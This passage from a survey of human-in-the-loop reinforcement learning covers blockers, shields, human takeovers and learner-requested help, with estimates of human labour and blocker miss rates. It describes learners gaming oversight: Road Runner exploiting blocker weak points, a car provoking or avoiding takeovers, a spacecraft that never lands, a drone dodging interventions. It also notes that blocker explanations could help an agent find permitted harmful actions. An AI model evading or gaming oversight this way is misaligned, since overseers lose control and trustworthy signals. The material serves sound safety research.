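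Human oversight also takes longer if dangers are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off ledges, which are spread over many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the learning agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that overseeing them would take a person at least a year. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they consider the fastest a person could go, the work would take 116 days without a break. At the speed of the Pong overseer, it would take two and a half years.

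A learner that explores more efficiently would reach the rooms sooner, but it might also learn to avoid the ledges sooner, so it could need either more or less of the overseer's time.

The researchers ran into this problem in Space Invaders. The learner starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. Instead, they started some episodes with the learner in the centre and some with it on the right, which kept the human phase to about four hours.

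In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that the overseer labelled about 40,000 frames in those four hours. They estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours, so the blocker saved most of the work. At the overseer's labelling rate, it would have taken 500 hours. The estimate may be lower because this learner chose an action only once every four frames.

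Starting the learner near danger shortens the time the overseer has to watch, but the overseer still has to stop 120 attempted catastrophes, whether they come in four hours or in 110 days. If the overseer misses one attempt in 1,000, the chance that at least one gets through is about 11%. The risk of training a blocker on real vetoes therefore grows with the number of examples the blocker needs.

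### How many tests a blocker would have to pass

Suppose a designer tests a finished blocker on 120 new catastrophes, and it misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^120, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.025. At 95% confidence, the designer can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 2.5%.

A miss rate of 2.5% would be too high even for Pong. The trained learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or 100 times in ten million frames. At a 2.5% miss rate, the chance that at least one of those 100 attempts would succeed is 92%. For a 99% chance of stopping all 100, the miss rate would have to be about one in 10,000, and the designer would need about 30,000 tests without a miss to establish this with 95% confidence. At Pong's rate of one catastrophe per 133 seconds of watching, collecting the test cases would take 46 days of continuous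 watching, or 76 years with a learner that already avoids danger.

These figures also assume that the catastrophes the learner attempts later are drawn at random from the same kinds as those in the test. The Road Runner learner violated this assumption. If 1% of the ways to die get past a blocker, a learner that runs into danger by accident will die about once in every 100 attempts, but one that earns points by dying will repeat whatever worked until nearly every attempt succeeds. A test on randomly chosen deaths would measure the same 1% miss rate in both cases.

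To solve this problem, the designer would have to test the blocker against a learner that is trying to get past it, then retrain the blocker on what the learner finds. More cases of the same kind would not solve it. Saunders and colleagues suggest several human phases, so that the overseer can label new situations as the learner's behaviour changes. Each extra phase takes more human time, and the formula doesn't give the number of phases needed.

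### What toy catastrophes and expert overseers can show

The catastrophes were harmless, so the researchers could let learners without a blocker cause thousands of them, count the blocker's misses directly, and repair the blocker afterwards, which nobody could do in real traffic.

The failures in these games are more informative than the successes. In Road Runner, the learner found the blocker's weak points by ordinary trial and error, without being designed to deceive it. There is little reason to think this would be harder in a more complicated environment, where the blocker would have more weak points. Pong was an easy case, because the rule depended only on the paddle's height and a very small network could learn it from 120 examples.

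All three catastrophes were also possible from the start of the game. If the catastrophe in Road Runner had been losing a life on level 2, the overseer would have had to watch until the learner got that far. Saunders and colleagues say this would have increased the human labour by orders of magnitude.

Two of the paper's authors served as the overseers. They had helped choose the catastrophes, so they knew exactly what to block, and they had good reason to pay attention. Their results probably show what the method can achieve with unusually good overseers. But the Road Runner labels still contained enough mistakes to change the death rate a lot.

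Recruited overseers may label less accurately than the authors did. In the *Q-OIL* study, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Knowing how to help a stalled robot is harder than seeing that a paddle is too low, but the figures are still a reason not to assume that ordinary overseers would match the authors.

### Using a learned model to save labour

Saunders and colleagues suggested that a learner with a model of its environment could identify some catastrophic actions without trying them. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tested such a model together with a blocker in two small grid worlds, one where the learner had to avoid fire and one where it had to avoid water. A person blocked unsafe actions for at most 1,000 steps, and then the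 blocker took over. Meanwhile, the learner built a model that predicted the next state and reward. It planned with this model for 150 episodes, and its successful episodes then gave an ordinary reinforcement learner a head start.

| Catastrophes during training | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Learner with model | 49 | 100 |
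| Learner with model and blocker | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, the model alone prevented more catastrophes than the blocker alone, and combining the two prevented the most. Both blockers were trained on the same 1,000 steps of human vetoes, so this comparison does not quite test how much human labour is needed.

Prakash and colleagues also tested blockers trained on 500 to 2,000 steps. They report that blockers trained alongside the model missed fewer catastrophes on average, but their figures show that those blockers caught an average of 98% of catastrophic actions, compared with 98.5% for blockers trained alongside the ordinary learner. The two kinds differed more in needless blocks. After 1,000 steps, 81% of the actions stopped by blockers trained alongside the model were unsafe, compared with 70% for the other kind.

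The water grid also shows that a blocker's test score can be a poor guide to its performance in use. The ordinary learner's blocker caught 96% of catastrophic actions in the test after 1,000 steps of training, but it reduced catastrophes during learning only from 188 to 157. With a miss rate of 4%, the learner would have had to attempt about 3,900 catastrophes for 157 to get through. It may have done so, since a blocked learner can try again in the same episode. Otherwise, it must have met situations that the blocker handled much worse than those in the test.

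### Checking several steps ahead

A blocker that judges one action at a time cannot prevent a crash if the fatal mistake comes long before it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a learned model to predict, before each action, where the current policy would lead over the next several steps. Four blockers scored each predicted state, and if any state's average score exceeded a threshold, a planner chose a safer action.

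Xu and colleagues compared two simulated pucks that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. Both had a top speed of 0.025 units per step. The first could change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it could stop in one step. The second could change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needed about 13 steps to stop from top speed. A version of HIRL that checked only the next step protected the first puck but not the second. Xu and colleagues' system had almost no catastrophes with either. With a simulated arm and a four-legged robot, it greatly reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

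The human phase took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five hours for the four-legged robot. The overseer only had to recognise contact with an obstacle, because the model predicted what would happen next, so each label took about 0.1 seconds. Three hours at that speed gives about 108,000 labels, five times as many as in Pong, in less time.

Xu and colleagues also increased the share of dangerous examples in two ways. They started some episodes near the obstacles, and they hid the penalty for collisions from the learner during the human phase so that it would not learn to stay away. Both methods follow from the cost formula because they keep the number of observations per catastrophe low. Hiding the penalty is harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot the designer would be deliberately keeping the learner from learning to avoid collisions, and someone would have to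 stop it each time it was about to hit something. Xu and colleagues suggest that records of past accidents could supply many of the examples instead.

Looking ahead adds another source of error: if the model wrongly predicts a clear path, the blockers will approve it, no matter how well they recognise collisions. The prediction must also reach far enough ahead for the system to act in time, and the designer has to know the task well enough to choose that distance. In the puck task, results changed little once the distance was sufficient.

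### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A model can also produce the dangerous examples, so that the learner doesn't have to attempt anything. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that works as follows:

1. The system learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour.
2. It uses the model to invent sequences of states and actions, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
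3. It trains a reward model to predict these labels, invents new sequences, and repeats the process until the person is satisfied.
4. The learner then acts in the real environment by planning with both models.

The system picks sequences whose predicted reward is uncertain, sequences whose predicted reward is very high or very low, and sequences unlike any the person has labelled. Those with high predicted reward are useful for finding exploits. If the environment model had been able to reproduce waiting for the Coyote in the corner, an overseer could have labelled that behaviour unsafe before the learner tried it.

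In a simple navigation task, ReQueST recognised every unsafe state and the learner never entered one after deployment. Methods that used labels only for real behaviour failed to recognise any, and their learners got caught in a trap 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour invented examples by starting the learner far from the trap during training, where it almost never reached it, and near the trap after deployment. The labels also came from simulated people, so these results do not measure human time or error.

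Rare catastrophes no longer require a lot of labelling, because the system can simulate as many as it needs. However, someone has to supply the recordings for the environment model. Reddy and colleagues recorded random behaviour and acknowledge that this may involve visiting unsafe states. They argue that collecting the data is easier to justify if the same model serves many tasks.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time real people spent training a learner to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. They spent another ten hours judging video clips of invented behaviour, drawing a curve for each clip to show how good or bad each moment was.

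The resulting learner had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learner, which fell more than 900 times in the best case. All the falls during training were contractors' mistakes. The learner was less capable, though, collecting two apples on average while the standard learner collected all three.

About 94% of the human time went into recording around ten million frames. Each frame took less than 0.06 seconds of a contractor's time, compared with 0.8 seconds to check a frame of Pong. Exploring takes little human time per frame because the person doesn't have to judge each one separately, but a detailed model of a 3D world needs a great many frames. The feedback was less of a constraint, since performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 curves.

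The recordings did not have to include accidents. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained one and repeated the process, the learner was about as safe as before, because it could learn from states close to the edge. This would not work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where only the robot's grip separates a safe state from an accident. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model also applies to porcelain. The method also requires people who can explore safely and recognise danger, and few people can do this for a task such as stunt flying in a helicopter.

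Later work reduced the time people spend giving feedback. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had a user drive a car inside the learned model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The user then spent about 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of clips from these drives and saying whether each clip was safe. ReQueST needed about 102 minutes of feedback, plus 242 minutes of waiting while the computer generated new sequences.

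These times exclude the 600 recorded drives used for the environment model. If each lasted about 30 seconds, like the drives inside the model, they add five hours. When the researchers deliberately changed answers to test the effect of errors, changing 60% of those about pairs of safe clips did little harm. But the learner's driving collapsed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. As in Road Runner, a small number of labels about danger mattered far more than the rest.

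### Blockers in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on blocking gets its rules from a source other than human vetoes. A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the learner's choices, usually by calculating their consequences from an explicit model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates such a model automatically for grid worlds with lava or a pursuer. Learners with shields had only a few accidents, while a learner without one earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. Shielding takes none of the overseer's time, but only because the program already contains a complete description of the danger.

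Shields can also work with models learned from experience. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model to find actions that would lead to unsafe states within a set number of steps, much as Xu and colleagues did. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield improves as the learner gathers data, and in most of the test environments it allowed about as many violations as a shield with perfect knowledge. But the learner gathers no data on actions that the shield forbids, so an overcautious shield may stay overcautious. The paper concludes that the learner must sometimes explore beyond the shield's limits, which brings back the risk of unsafe actions.

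In robotics, researchers have also automated interventions that have little to do with danger. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that most human help in training a robot arm goes to robots that are safe but stuck. Their program predicts whether the robot is making progress. If progress stalls, the program steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier episode. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. These figures don't include the human work in the earlier episodes the program learned from. In a later version, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the program keeps learning alongside the robot, and a person can still take over for safety.

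A falling number of interventions can also mean that the learner is avoiding the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated spacecraft that an overseer stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid being stopped learned never to land. The researchers solved this by keeping the learner close to an earlier policy that already reflected some knowledge of the task. The learners in HIRL were less prone to this problem because they also received the game's ordinary rewards.

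For AI agents that operate computers, a language model can act as the blocker without any training on vetoes. The blocker in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. When it blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another. Using such a model removes the human phase, but the designer still needs enough dangerous test cases to estimate the miss rate. The explanations could also make it easier for an agent to find a harmful action that the blocker allows.

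Many such systems send doubtful actions to a person for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, objects that developers usually evaluate them as if that person were always available and never wrong. Suppose one action in 100,000 is catastrophic and the blocker flags 1% of safe actions. The reviewer then sees about 1,000 false alarms for every catastrophic action. A lower threshold would catch more catastrophic actions but also raise more false alarms, and a tired reviewer might then approve a catastrophic action. Turan's evidence for this is a mathematical model of fatigue that has not yet been tested on real reviewers.

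## Experiments in which a person decides when to take over

A person who takes the controls shows the agent both which actions to stop and what to do instead, whereas a blocker learns from its overseer only which actions to stop. Researchers have used such takeovers to train simulated cars, drones and robot arms, in most cases within three hours per task. The person has to watch throughout and decide when to step in, so the results depend on how promptly and consistently people intervene.

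### Three signals from one takeover

Suppose a learner is driving a car and drifts towards a parked van. The person watching takes the wheel, steers around the van and hands back control. The learner can copy the person's steering. It can also treat the takeover as evidence that its last action was bad, and treat the earlier minutes without a takeover as approval, since the person saw how it was driving and left it alone.

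HG-DAgger copies the person's actions and ignores the other two signals. Later methods use those signals to learn more from each takeover, but they assume that people react in time. At ten steps per second, if a person needs one second to react, ten steps of drifting are recorded as approved driving. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that overseers may be distracted and that some small errors become visible only after they have added up, and it finds that late takeovers can make the final policy significantly worse. An earlier remedy was to mark the states just before each takeover as bad, but with long delays the learner has to treat a much longer stretch of its own driving as possibly bad.

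If the person misses an error completely, no takeover follows to correct the record. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give a formula for the effect on safety during training. The share of steps that go against the person's wishes is at most

κ + εψ,

where κ is the share of steps on which the learner does something unwanted and the person lets it pass, ψ is the share of steps under human control, and ε is the person's own error rate at the controls. If κ is 0.1%, ε is 0.5% and ψ is 40%, the limit is 0.3%, or 120 steps in 40,000. If the person stops taking over and κ stays the same, the limit is still 40 steps, and a learner that reads silence as approval would treat all of them as good driving.

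*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects learning from takeovers because ordinary drivers may be too inconsistent. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested the timing of takeovers in a driving simulator, using a scripted overseer that took over when it predicted a collision and had a way to avoid it. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%, while taking over earlier brought no clear benefit.

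### Learning to drive without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car from human takeovers alone, with no reward for driving well. In their method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel, presses a paddle to take over, and drives until the danger has passed.

The learner builds a proxy value function that estimates how desirable the person would find each action in each state. At every step of a takeover, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the learner would have taken. The usual update rule of reinforcement learning passes these values back to earlier steps. The learner also gets a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores whatever the person permits.

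The learner can exploit this by causing takeovers, which raise its value estimates because stretches under human control have high values. In a run with no penalty for takeovers, it drove straight towards the edge of the road, and in tests without a person it never reached its destination.

A flat penalty for each takeover also failed, because the car learned to stay where it started. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute this to people's late reactions. By the time the person grabs the wheel, the learner may already be steering away from the danger, and a flat penalty then punishes the correct action. HACO instead penalizes the learner according to how much its action differs from the person's. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only to the first step of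 each takeover.

Li, Peng and Zhou ran the main experiment three times, with one person supervising each run. On average, the person controlled the car for 8,316 of 30,000 steps, or about 14 of 50 minutes, and this share fell gradually during training. The car had about 30 collisions in training. When tested afterwards in 50 new scenes, it reached its destination in 83% of episodes, compared with 98% for a human driver, and averaged 0.79 collisions per episode, compared with 0.16 for the human.

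The best ordinary reinforcement learner had a similar success rate, 82%, but needed a million steps and had about 2,770 collisions during training. HACO had 92 times fewer collisions, mostly because its training was much shorter. Per thousand steps, the ordinary learner had 2.8 collisions and HACO had 1.0, although the ordinary learner's rate was probably higher early in training.

How the person intervened also affected the outcome. In one run, the person took over less often and for longer each time. This gave the learner fewer penalties to learn from, and its success rate fell to 40%. People usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the learner came to drive slowly and give way too often.

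### Proxy values and predicted paths

Peng and colleagues' proxy value propagation (PVP) simplifies HACO. It sets the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the rejected action to −1, with no separate penalty for takeovers. These values then spread to all other steps, including those where the person did not intervene.

The same numbers do not work as rewards. Only the person's action takes effect during a takeover, so nobody knows what the rejected action would have led to, and the learner can never receive the −1. It would collect +1 at every step under human control and learn to misbehave so that the person kept driving. In a preliminary experiment, a learner trained this way learned nothing useful, however much help it received.

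In CARLA, a second driving simulator, success fell from 73% to 33% when the researchers discarded the untouched steps. Those steps contain information about how the car moves as well as the person's tacit approval, so the drop does not measure the value of approval alone. Peng and colleagues also assume that the person is attentive throughout.

Because takeovers become rare as the learner improves, PVP takes half of each training batch from steps under human control. Otherwise, the learner could forget brief but important lessons. For example, it sometimes failed to pull away at the start of an episode even though the person had shown it how several times.

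Five students took part. In the main driving test, people controlled 14,600 of 40,000 steps, in sessions of about an hour. The car crashed 77 times during training. The best saved version of the learner reached its destination in 86% of test episodes, with 0.9 crashes per episode. When people drove the whole way themselves, they crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, so some of the 77 training crashes may have happened while a person was driving. Still, having a person ready to take over did not keep the car safe. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the person controlled only 1,200 of 20,000 steps, and training took 16 minutes.

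Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to give the person more warning. Once a second, their method, PPL, predicts where the car's current action would take it over the next ten steps and draws the path on the screen. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash.

PPL also applies each correction to several future states. If the person steers left where the learner would have gone straight, PPL trains the learner to prefer steering left both there and in the next four predicted states. This assumes that the same correction would be right in all of them. Using more predicted states gives the learner more examples but makes them less accurate. In the driving task, four worked best.

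Five students again took part. In 12-minute sessions, they controlled 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the takeover rate fell during training. The learner then succeeded in 76% of test episodes. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) applies the idea to physical robots by showing the planned motion in the operator's view of the workspace. The method compares the robot's planned motion with what the operator did from the same position, so it need not assume that one correction fits several states.

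### The same methods with other overseers

HACO did much worse in later tests, succeeding in 14% of episodes in the PVP study and 11% in the PPL study, compared with 83% originally. Peng and Zhou co-wrote all three papers, so they knew the method well. The PPL study used a third as many training steps as the original, but the PVP study used more. The original experiment used a steering wheel and the PVP comparison used a keyboard, and different people may have taken over at different moments. Whatever the reason, a success rate from three runs is weak evidence of how well the method will work with another person and different controls.

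Cai and colleagues also repeated their comparison with a scripted overseer, a trained neural network that took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. For all seven methods that relied on an overseer during training, the network controlled a smaller share of steps than people had, and the success rate was higher. For HACO, the share fell from 63% to 26% and success rose from 11% to 36%. For PPL, the share fell from 29% to 20% and success rose from 76% to 80%, after only 6,000 steps.

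The network drove worse than the people, with a success rate of 83% compared with 95%. It was probably a better teacher because it applied the same rule every time, while the people had also been told to teach the car their own driving preferences. Studies with scripted overseers therefore probably underestimate how much help a learner needs from people.

### Drones and unskilled overseers

*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on a physical machine, in which an overseer took over a drone to keep it from hitting obstacles. The learner received a reward for flying towards a goal and a penalty for every step under the overseer's control. It also imitated what the overseer did during takeovers.

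In simulation, the overseer was a program that planned routes from a complete map and decided when to take over by imitating people's decisions in 50,000 recorded frames. It prevented about 95% of collisions, and the researchers removed the rest from the training data. After a million frames, the learner flew through ten new scenes without a collision, while an ordinary reinforcement learner collided in 22.5% of tests and DAgger in 24%.

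A person first flew the physical drone by hand for 100,000 frames to adapt the policy from simulation. An operator then watched the drone fly between foam pillars and took over when necessary. The share of time under human control fell substantially but stayed above the level in simulation, which was below 1%. The real sensors were noisier, and the drone's reactions lagged by up to 0.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues never tested the drone without the operator because that would have been unsafe.

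These methods still copy the overseer's actions, which is a problem if the overseer lacks skill. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people often find it easier to recognise a mistake than to correct it. If a driver brakes hard just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver will learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. RLIF gives the learner a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid takeovers.

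The RLIF experiments used scripted overseers of different skill. On a simulated walking robot, one overseer scored only about 20% of what a good policy earns. HG-DAgger, which copied the overseer, scored 12%, while RLIF scored 103%. But this overseer used a very accurate rating of the robot's actions to decide when to take over. RLIF scored only 19% when takeovers were random and 34% when the rating was poor. RLIF can therefore learn well from poor corrections, but not when the takeovers are badly timed.

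Some evidence suggests that real takeovers are informative in this way. In the *Q-OIL* study, people tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled, even though many of their corrections were poor. RLIF also worked on a physical robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to insert a peg in six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in seven rounds. It then inserted the peg in all 20 trials and unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20. With so few trials, the true failure rate on the peg task could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

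### Robot arms that need no more help

The most successful of these experiments used takeovers together with an ordinary reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms in 12 skills, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. An operator collects about 1,200 images of success and failure, which takes around five minutes, and a classifier learns to recognise success. Its verdict is the robot's reward.
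2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The robot learns from its own attempts, the demonstrations and the takeovers. Because it also has a reward, it can abandon a human correction that turns out to work badly.

Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every skill except the timing belt, which took six. Each policy then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, which rules out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. In the tasks for which the paper plots takeovers, the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and were slower. Most of these were trained by HG-DAgger with a similar number of takeovers.

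Takeovers were essential for some skills. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card and never fitted a car dashboard. It still learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly, so how much help it needed depended heavily on the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues do not report how many operators took part or count accidents. A low-level controller limited the robot's movements so that it could try random actions safely, and the assembled computer still started up afterwards. Most errors in these tasks wasted a few seconds, so the experiments provide little evidence about learning where one error is fatal.

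More recent systems take more account of the quality of the human's corrections. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots, which are hard to steer remotely, and treats every takeover as a mixture of good and bad actions. *BEE* (2026) adapts large pretrained robot models. It criticises an earlier method for giving the whole correction in each state a single level of trust, because a person may, for example, move the arm accurately sideways but not downwards. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests how effectively a new method uses human guidance by comparing it with HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and a third method on five physical tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations per task.

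The table compares the main experiments. The last column gives results without an overseer.

| Method | Overseer | Steps under overseer's control | Total training | Takeover rate | Accidents in training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | One person per run, three runs | 8,316 (28%) | 30,000 steps, 50 minutes | Fell gradually | 30 | 83% success |
| PVP | Five people | 14,600 (37%) | 40,000 steps, about an hour | Fell | 77 | 86% success |
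| PPL | Five people | 2,900 (29%) | 10,000 steps, 12 minutes | Fell | No total given | 76% success |
| PPL | Program | 1,200 (20%) | 6,000 steps | Not given | Not given | 80% success |
| Drone, simulated | Program | No total given | 1 million frames | Fell below 1% | Removed from data | No collisions in ten scenes |
| Drone, physical | One operator at a time | No total given | Rounds of 5,000 frames | Fell, but stayed above 1% | Not given | Not tested |
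| RLIF, peg | Human operator | Not given | Six rounds, 20 minutes | Not given | Not given | 100% of 20 trials |
| HIL-SERL | Human operators, number not given | No total given | 1–2.5 hours for most skills | Fell to 0% | Not given | 100% of 100 trials per skill |

### What a falling takeover rate shows

In HIL-SERL, the falling takeover rate clearly reflected learning, because the robots later succeeded without help. The takeover-rate curve alone would have been weaker evidence because it shows an average over 20 episodes, and a robot that still needed help in one episode out of ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row without a takeover. The operators also deliberately intervened less as the robot improved, so the curve partly reflects their plan.

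An overseer can become more tolerant without meaning to. Suppose a learner makes 40 errors an hour and never improves. If the overseer steps in for 90% of them in the first hour and 50% in the fourth, the errors let through rise from 4 to 20 an hour, while takeovers fall from 36 to 20. A graph of takeovers alone would make the learner appear to improve. In the drone simulation, by contrast, the takeover rate never reached zero, partly because the overseer sometimes stepped in when the drone would have avoided the obstacle by itself.

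A learner can also reduce takeovers without learning the task. HACO's car did this by staying still when it faced a flat penalty, much like the simulated spacecraft that never landed. In a less obvious case, Wang and colleagues found that one version of their drone learned to avoid takeovers but did not imitate the overseer's actions. Its takeover rate was acceptable while the overseer was present, but without the overseer it collided in 42% of tests. It had not learned what to do in the dangerous states because the overseer had always been in control there.

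The intervention rate also falls if the learner keeps facing the same situations. A drone that repeats one course can learn that course and still need help on the next. Wang and colleagues therefore rearranged the pillars after every few flights and measured progress in two separate layouts. HACO was also tested in new scenes. PVP's CARLA test, however, used the same town as its training, so the 73% success rate there is weaker evidence that the car could drive elsewhere.

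Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by reporting more than one number. *I3L* (2026), which trains mobile robots, records the number of takeovers, their duration and their share of the time in each round. It also gives each operator's share since training began, so a good final round is less likely to obscure frequent or long takeovers early on. Researchers still need to test the learner without the overseer to find out whether it can do the task alone, and in new situations to find out where it can.

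None of these measures includes the time people spend watching. HACO's overseers drove for about 14 minutes but had to pay attention for 50. PPL's overseers drove for about three and a half minutes out of 12. Training all 12 HIL-SERL skills took nearly 24 hours, and the operator had to be ready to step in during most of that time, even when the takeover rate was close to zero.

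## Experiments in which the learner decides when to ask

If the learner decides when to ask for help, the overseer no longer has to watch all the time. But the learner then has to judge its own competence, and the overseer may not be watching when it misjudges.

### Spending a fixed amount of advice

One way to limit human effort is to fix the amount of help in advance and look for the best moments to use it. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program advise a learner on which action to take, but only a set number of times. They compared four rules:

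- Early advising gives advice in the first states the learner meets until the allowance runs out.
- Importance advising saves advice for states where the choice matters. The overseer estimates the total reward that would follow from each available action, and gives advice if the best and worst estimates differ by more than a threshold.
- Mistake correcting also requires the learner to announce its action first. The overseer gives advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
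- Predictive advising works in the same way, but the overseer predicts the learner's action from its past behaviour.

In the game Pac-Man, the learner trained for 1,000 games, and the overseer could give 1,000 pieces of advice in total, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. With a simple description of the game, every rule made learning significantly faster. With a richer description, which allowed higher scores but took longer to learn, early advising gave no significant benefit, but the other three rules still helped. Mistake correcting worked best. In Mountain Car, an easier task with a limit of 100 pieces of advice, importance advising and mistake correcting had small advantages. Predictive advising did no better than early advising in most tests there, because the overseer correctly predicted only about half of the learner's actions.

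The comparison slightly favours the rules that use importance, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each and reported the best. The allowance also doesn't count the overseer's attention. With the richer description, the best version of mistake correcting spread its 1,000 pieces of advice over 100 games of up to 2,000 moves each, so the overseer had to check up to 200,000 moves. A person working at the speed of the Pong overseer, 0.8 seconds per observation, would need up to 44 hours.

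Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, counted the overseer's attention as well as the advice given, and proposed rules in which the learner and the overseer jointly decide when advice is given. If the learner alone decides, the overseer doesn't have to watch. But the learner can't use Torrey and Taylor's measure of importance, which comes from an overseer that has already mastered the task, so it needs another way to tell when it needs help.

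### Predicting the learner's error

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses a second neural network to predict when the learner's action would differ too much from the overseer's. It works as follows:

1. The learner and the second network train on recordings of the overseer's driving.
2. At each step, the second network predicts whether the learner's steering would differ from the overseer's by more than a threshold.
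3. If so, the overseer drives, and the system stores the state with the overseer's action. Otherwise, the learner drives and the state gets no label.
4. Both networks retrain on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and the threshold was a difference of 0.05. At the start, the learner exceeded that threshold in about 20% of the recorded states.

Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, where the overseer was a program that knew the exact position of every car. SafeDAgger collected 70,000 labels in three rounds, after which the learner drove perfectly on three new tracks. Basic DAgger, which labels every state, would have needed up to 390,000 labels per round. However, Zhang and Cho compared SafeDAgger with a version of DAgger trained on a random sample of the same size, which learned more slowly. The experiment therefore shows that a learner improves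 faster with well-chosen labels than with random ones, but not that SafeDAgger saves hundreds of thousands of labels per round.

The second network was also useful before any of this extra training. A learner trained only on recordings drove perfectly on the test tracks when it could hand over control, which it did 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. But the threshold applied only to steering, so a learner that steered correctly and failed to brake would have counted as safe.

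### Disagreement among several models

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained several networks on the same task and measured how much their proposed actions differed. The networks tend to agree in states that resemble many in the training data and diverge elsewhere.

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Their average is 0.10 and their variance is 0.0002. In another state they propose −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is again 0.10, but the variance is 0.116. With a threshold of 0.02, the learner would act in the first state and hand over control in the second.

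EnsembleDAgger also compares the average with the overseer's own action, and lets the learner act only if both the variance and the difference are small. On a simulated pendulum, the difference alone was a poor guide because the learner's action sometimes matched the overseer's by chance in dangerous, unfamiliar states. The variance rule kept the learner to states near those in its data. On a simulated running robot, this rule also produced a better learner for the same loss of reward during training.

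Menda and colleagues' method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the overseer supplies an action at every step, whether or not the system uses it, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out. Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce queries within an episode, and programs supplied all the labels. They contributed a measure of unfamiliarity that later methods use to decide when to ask.

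### Why one long takeover can cost less than several short ones

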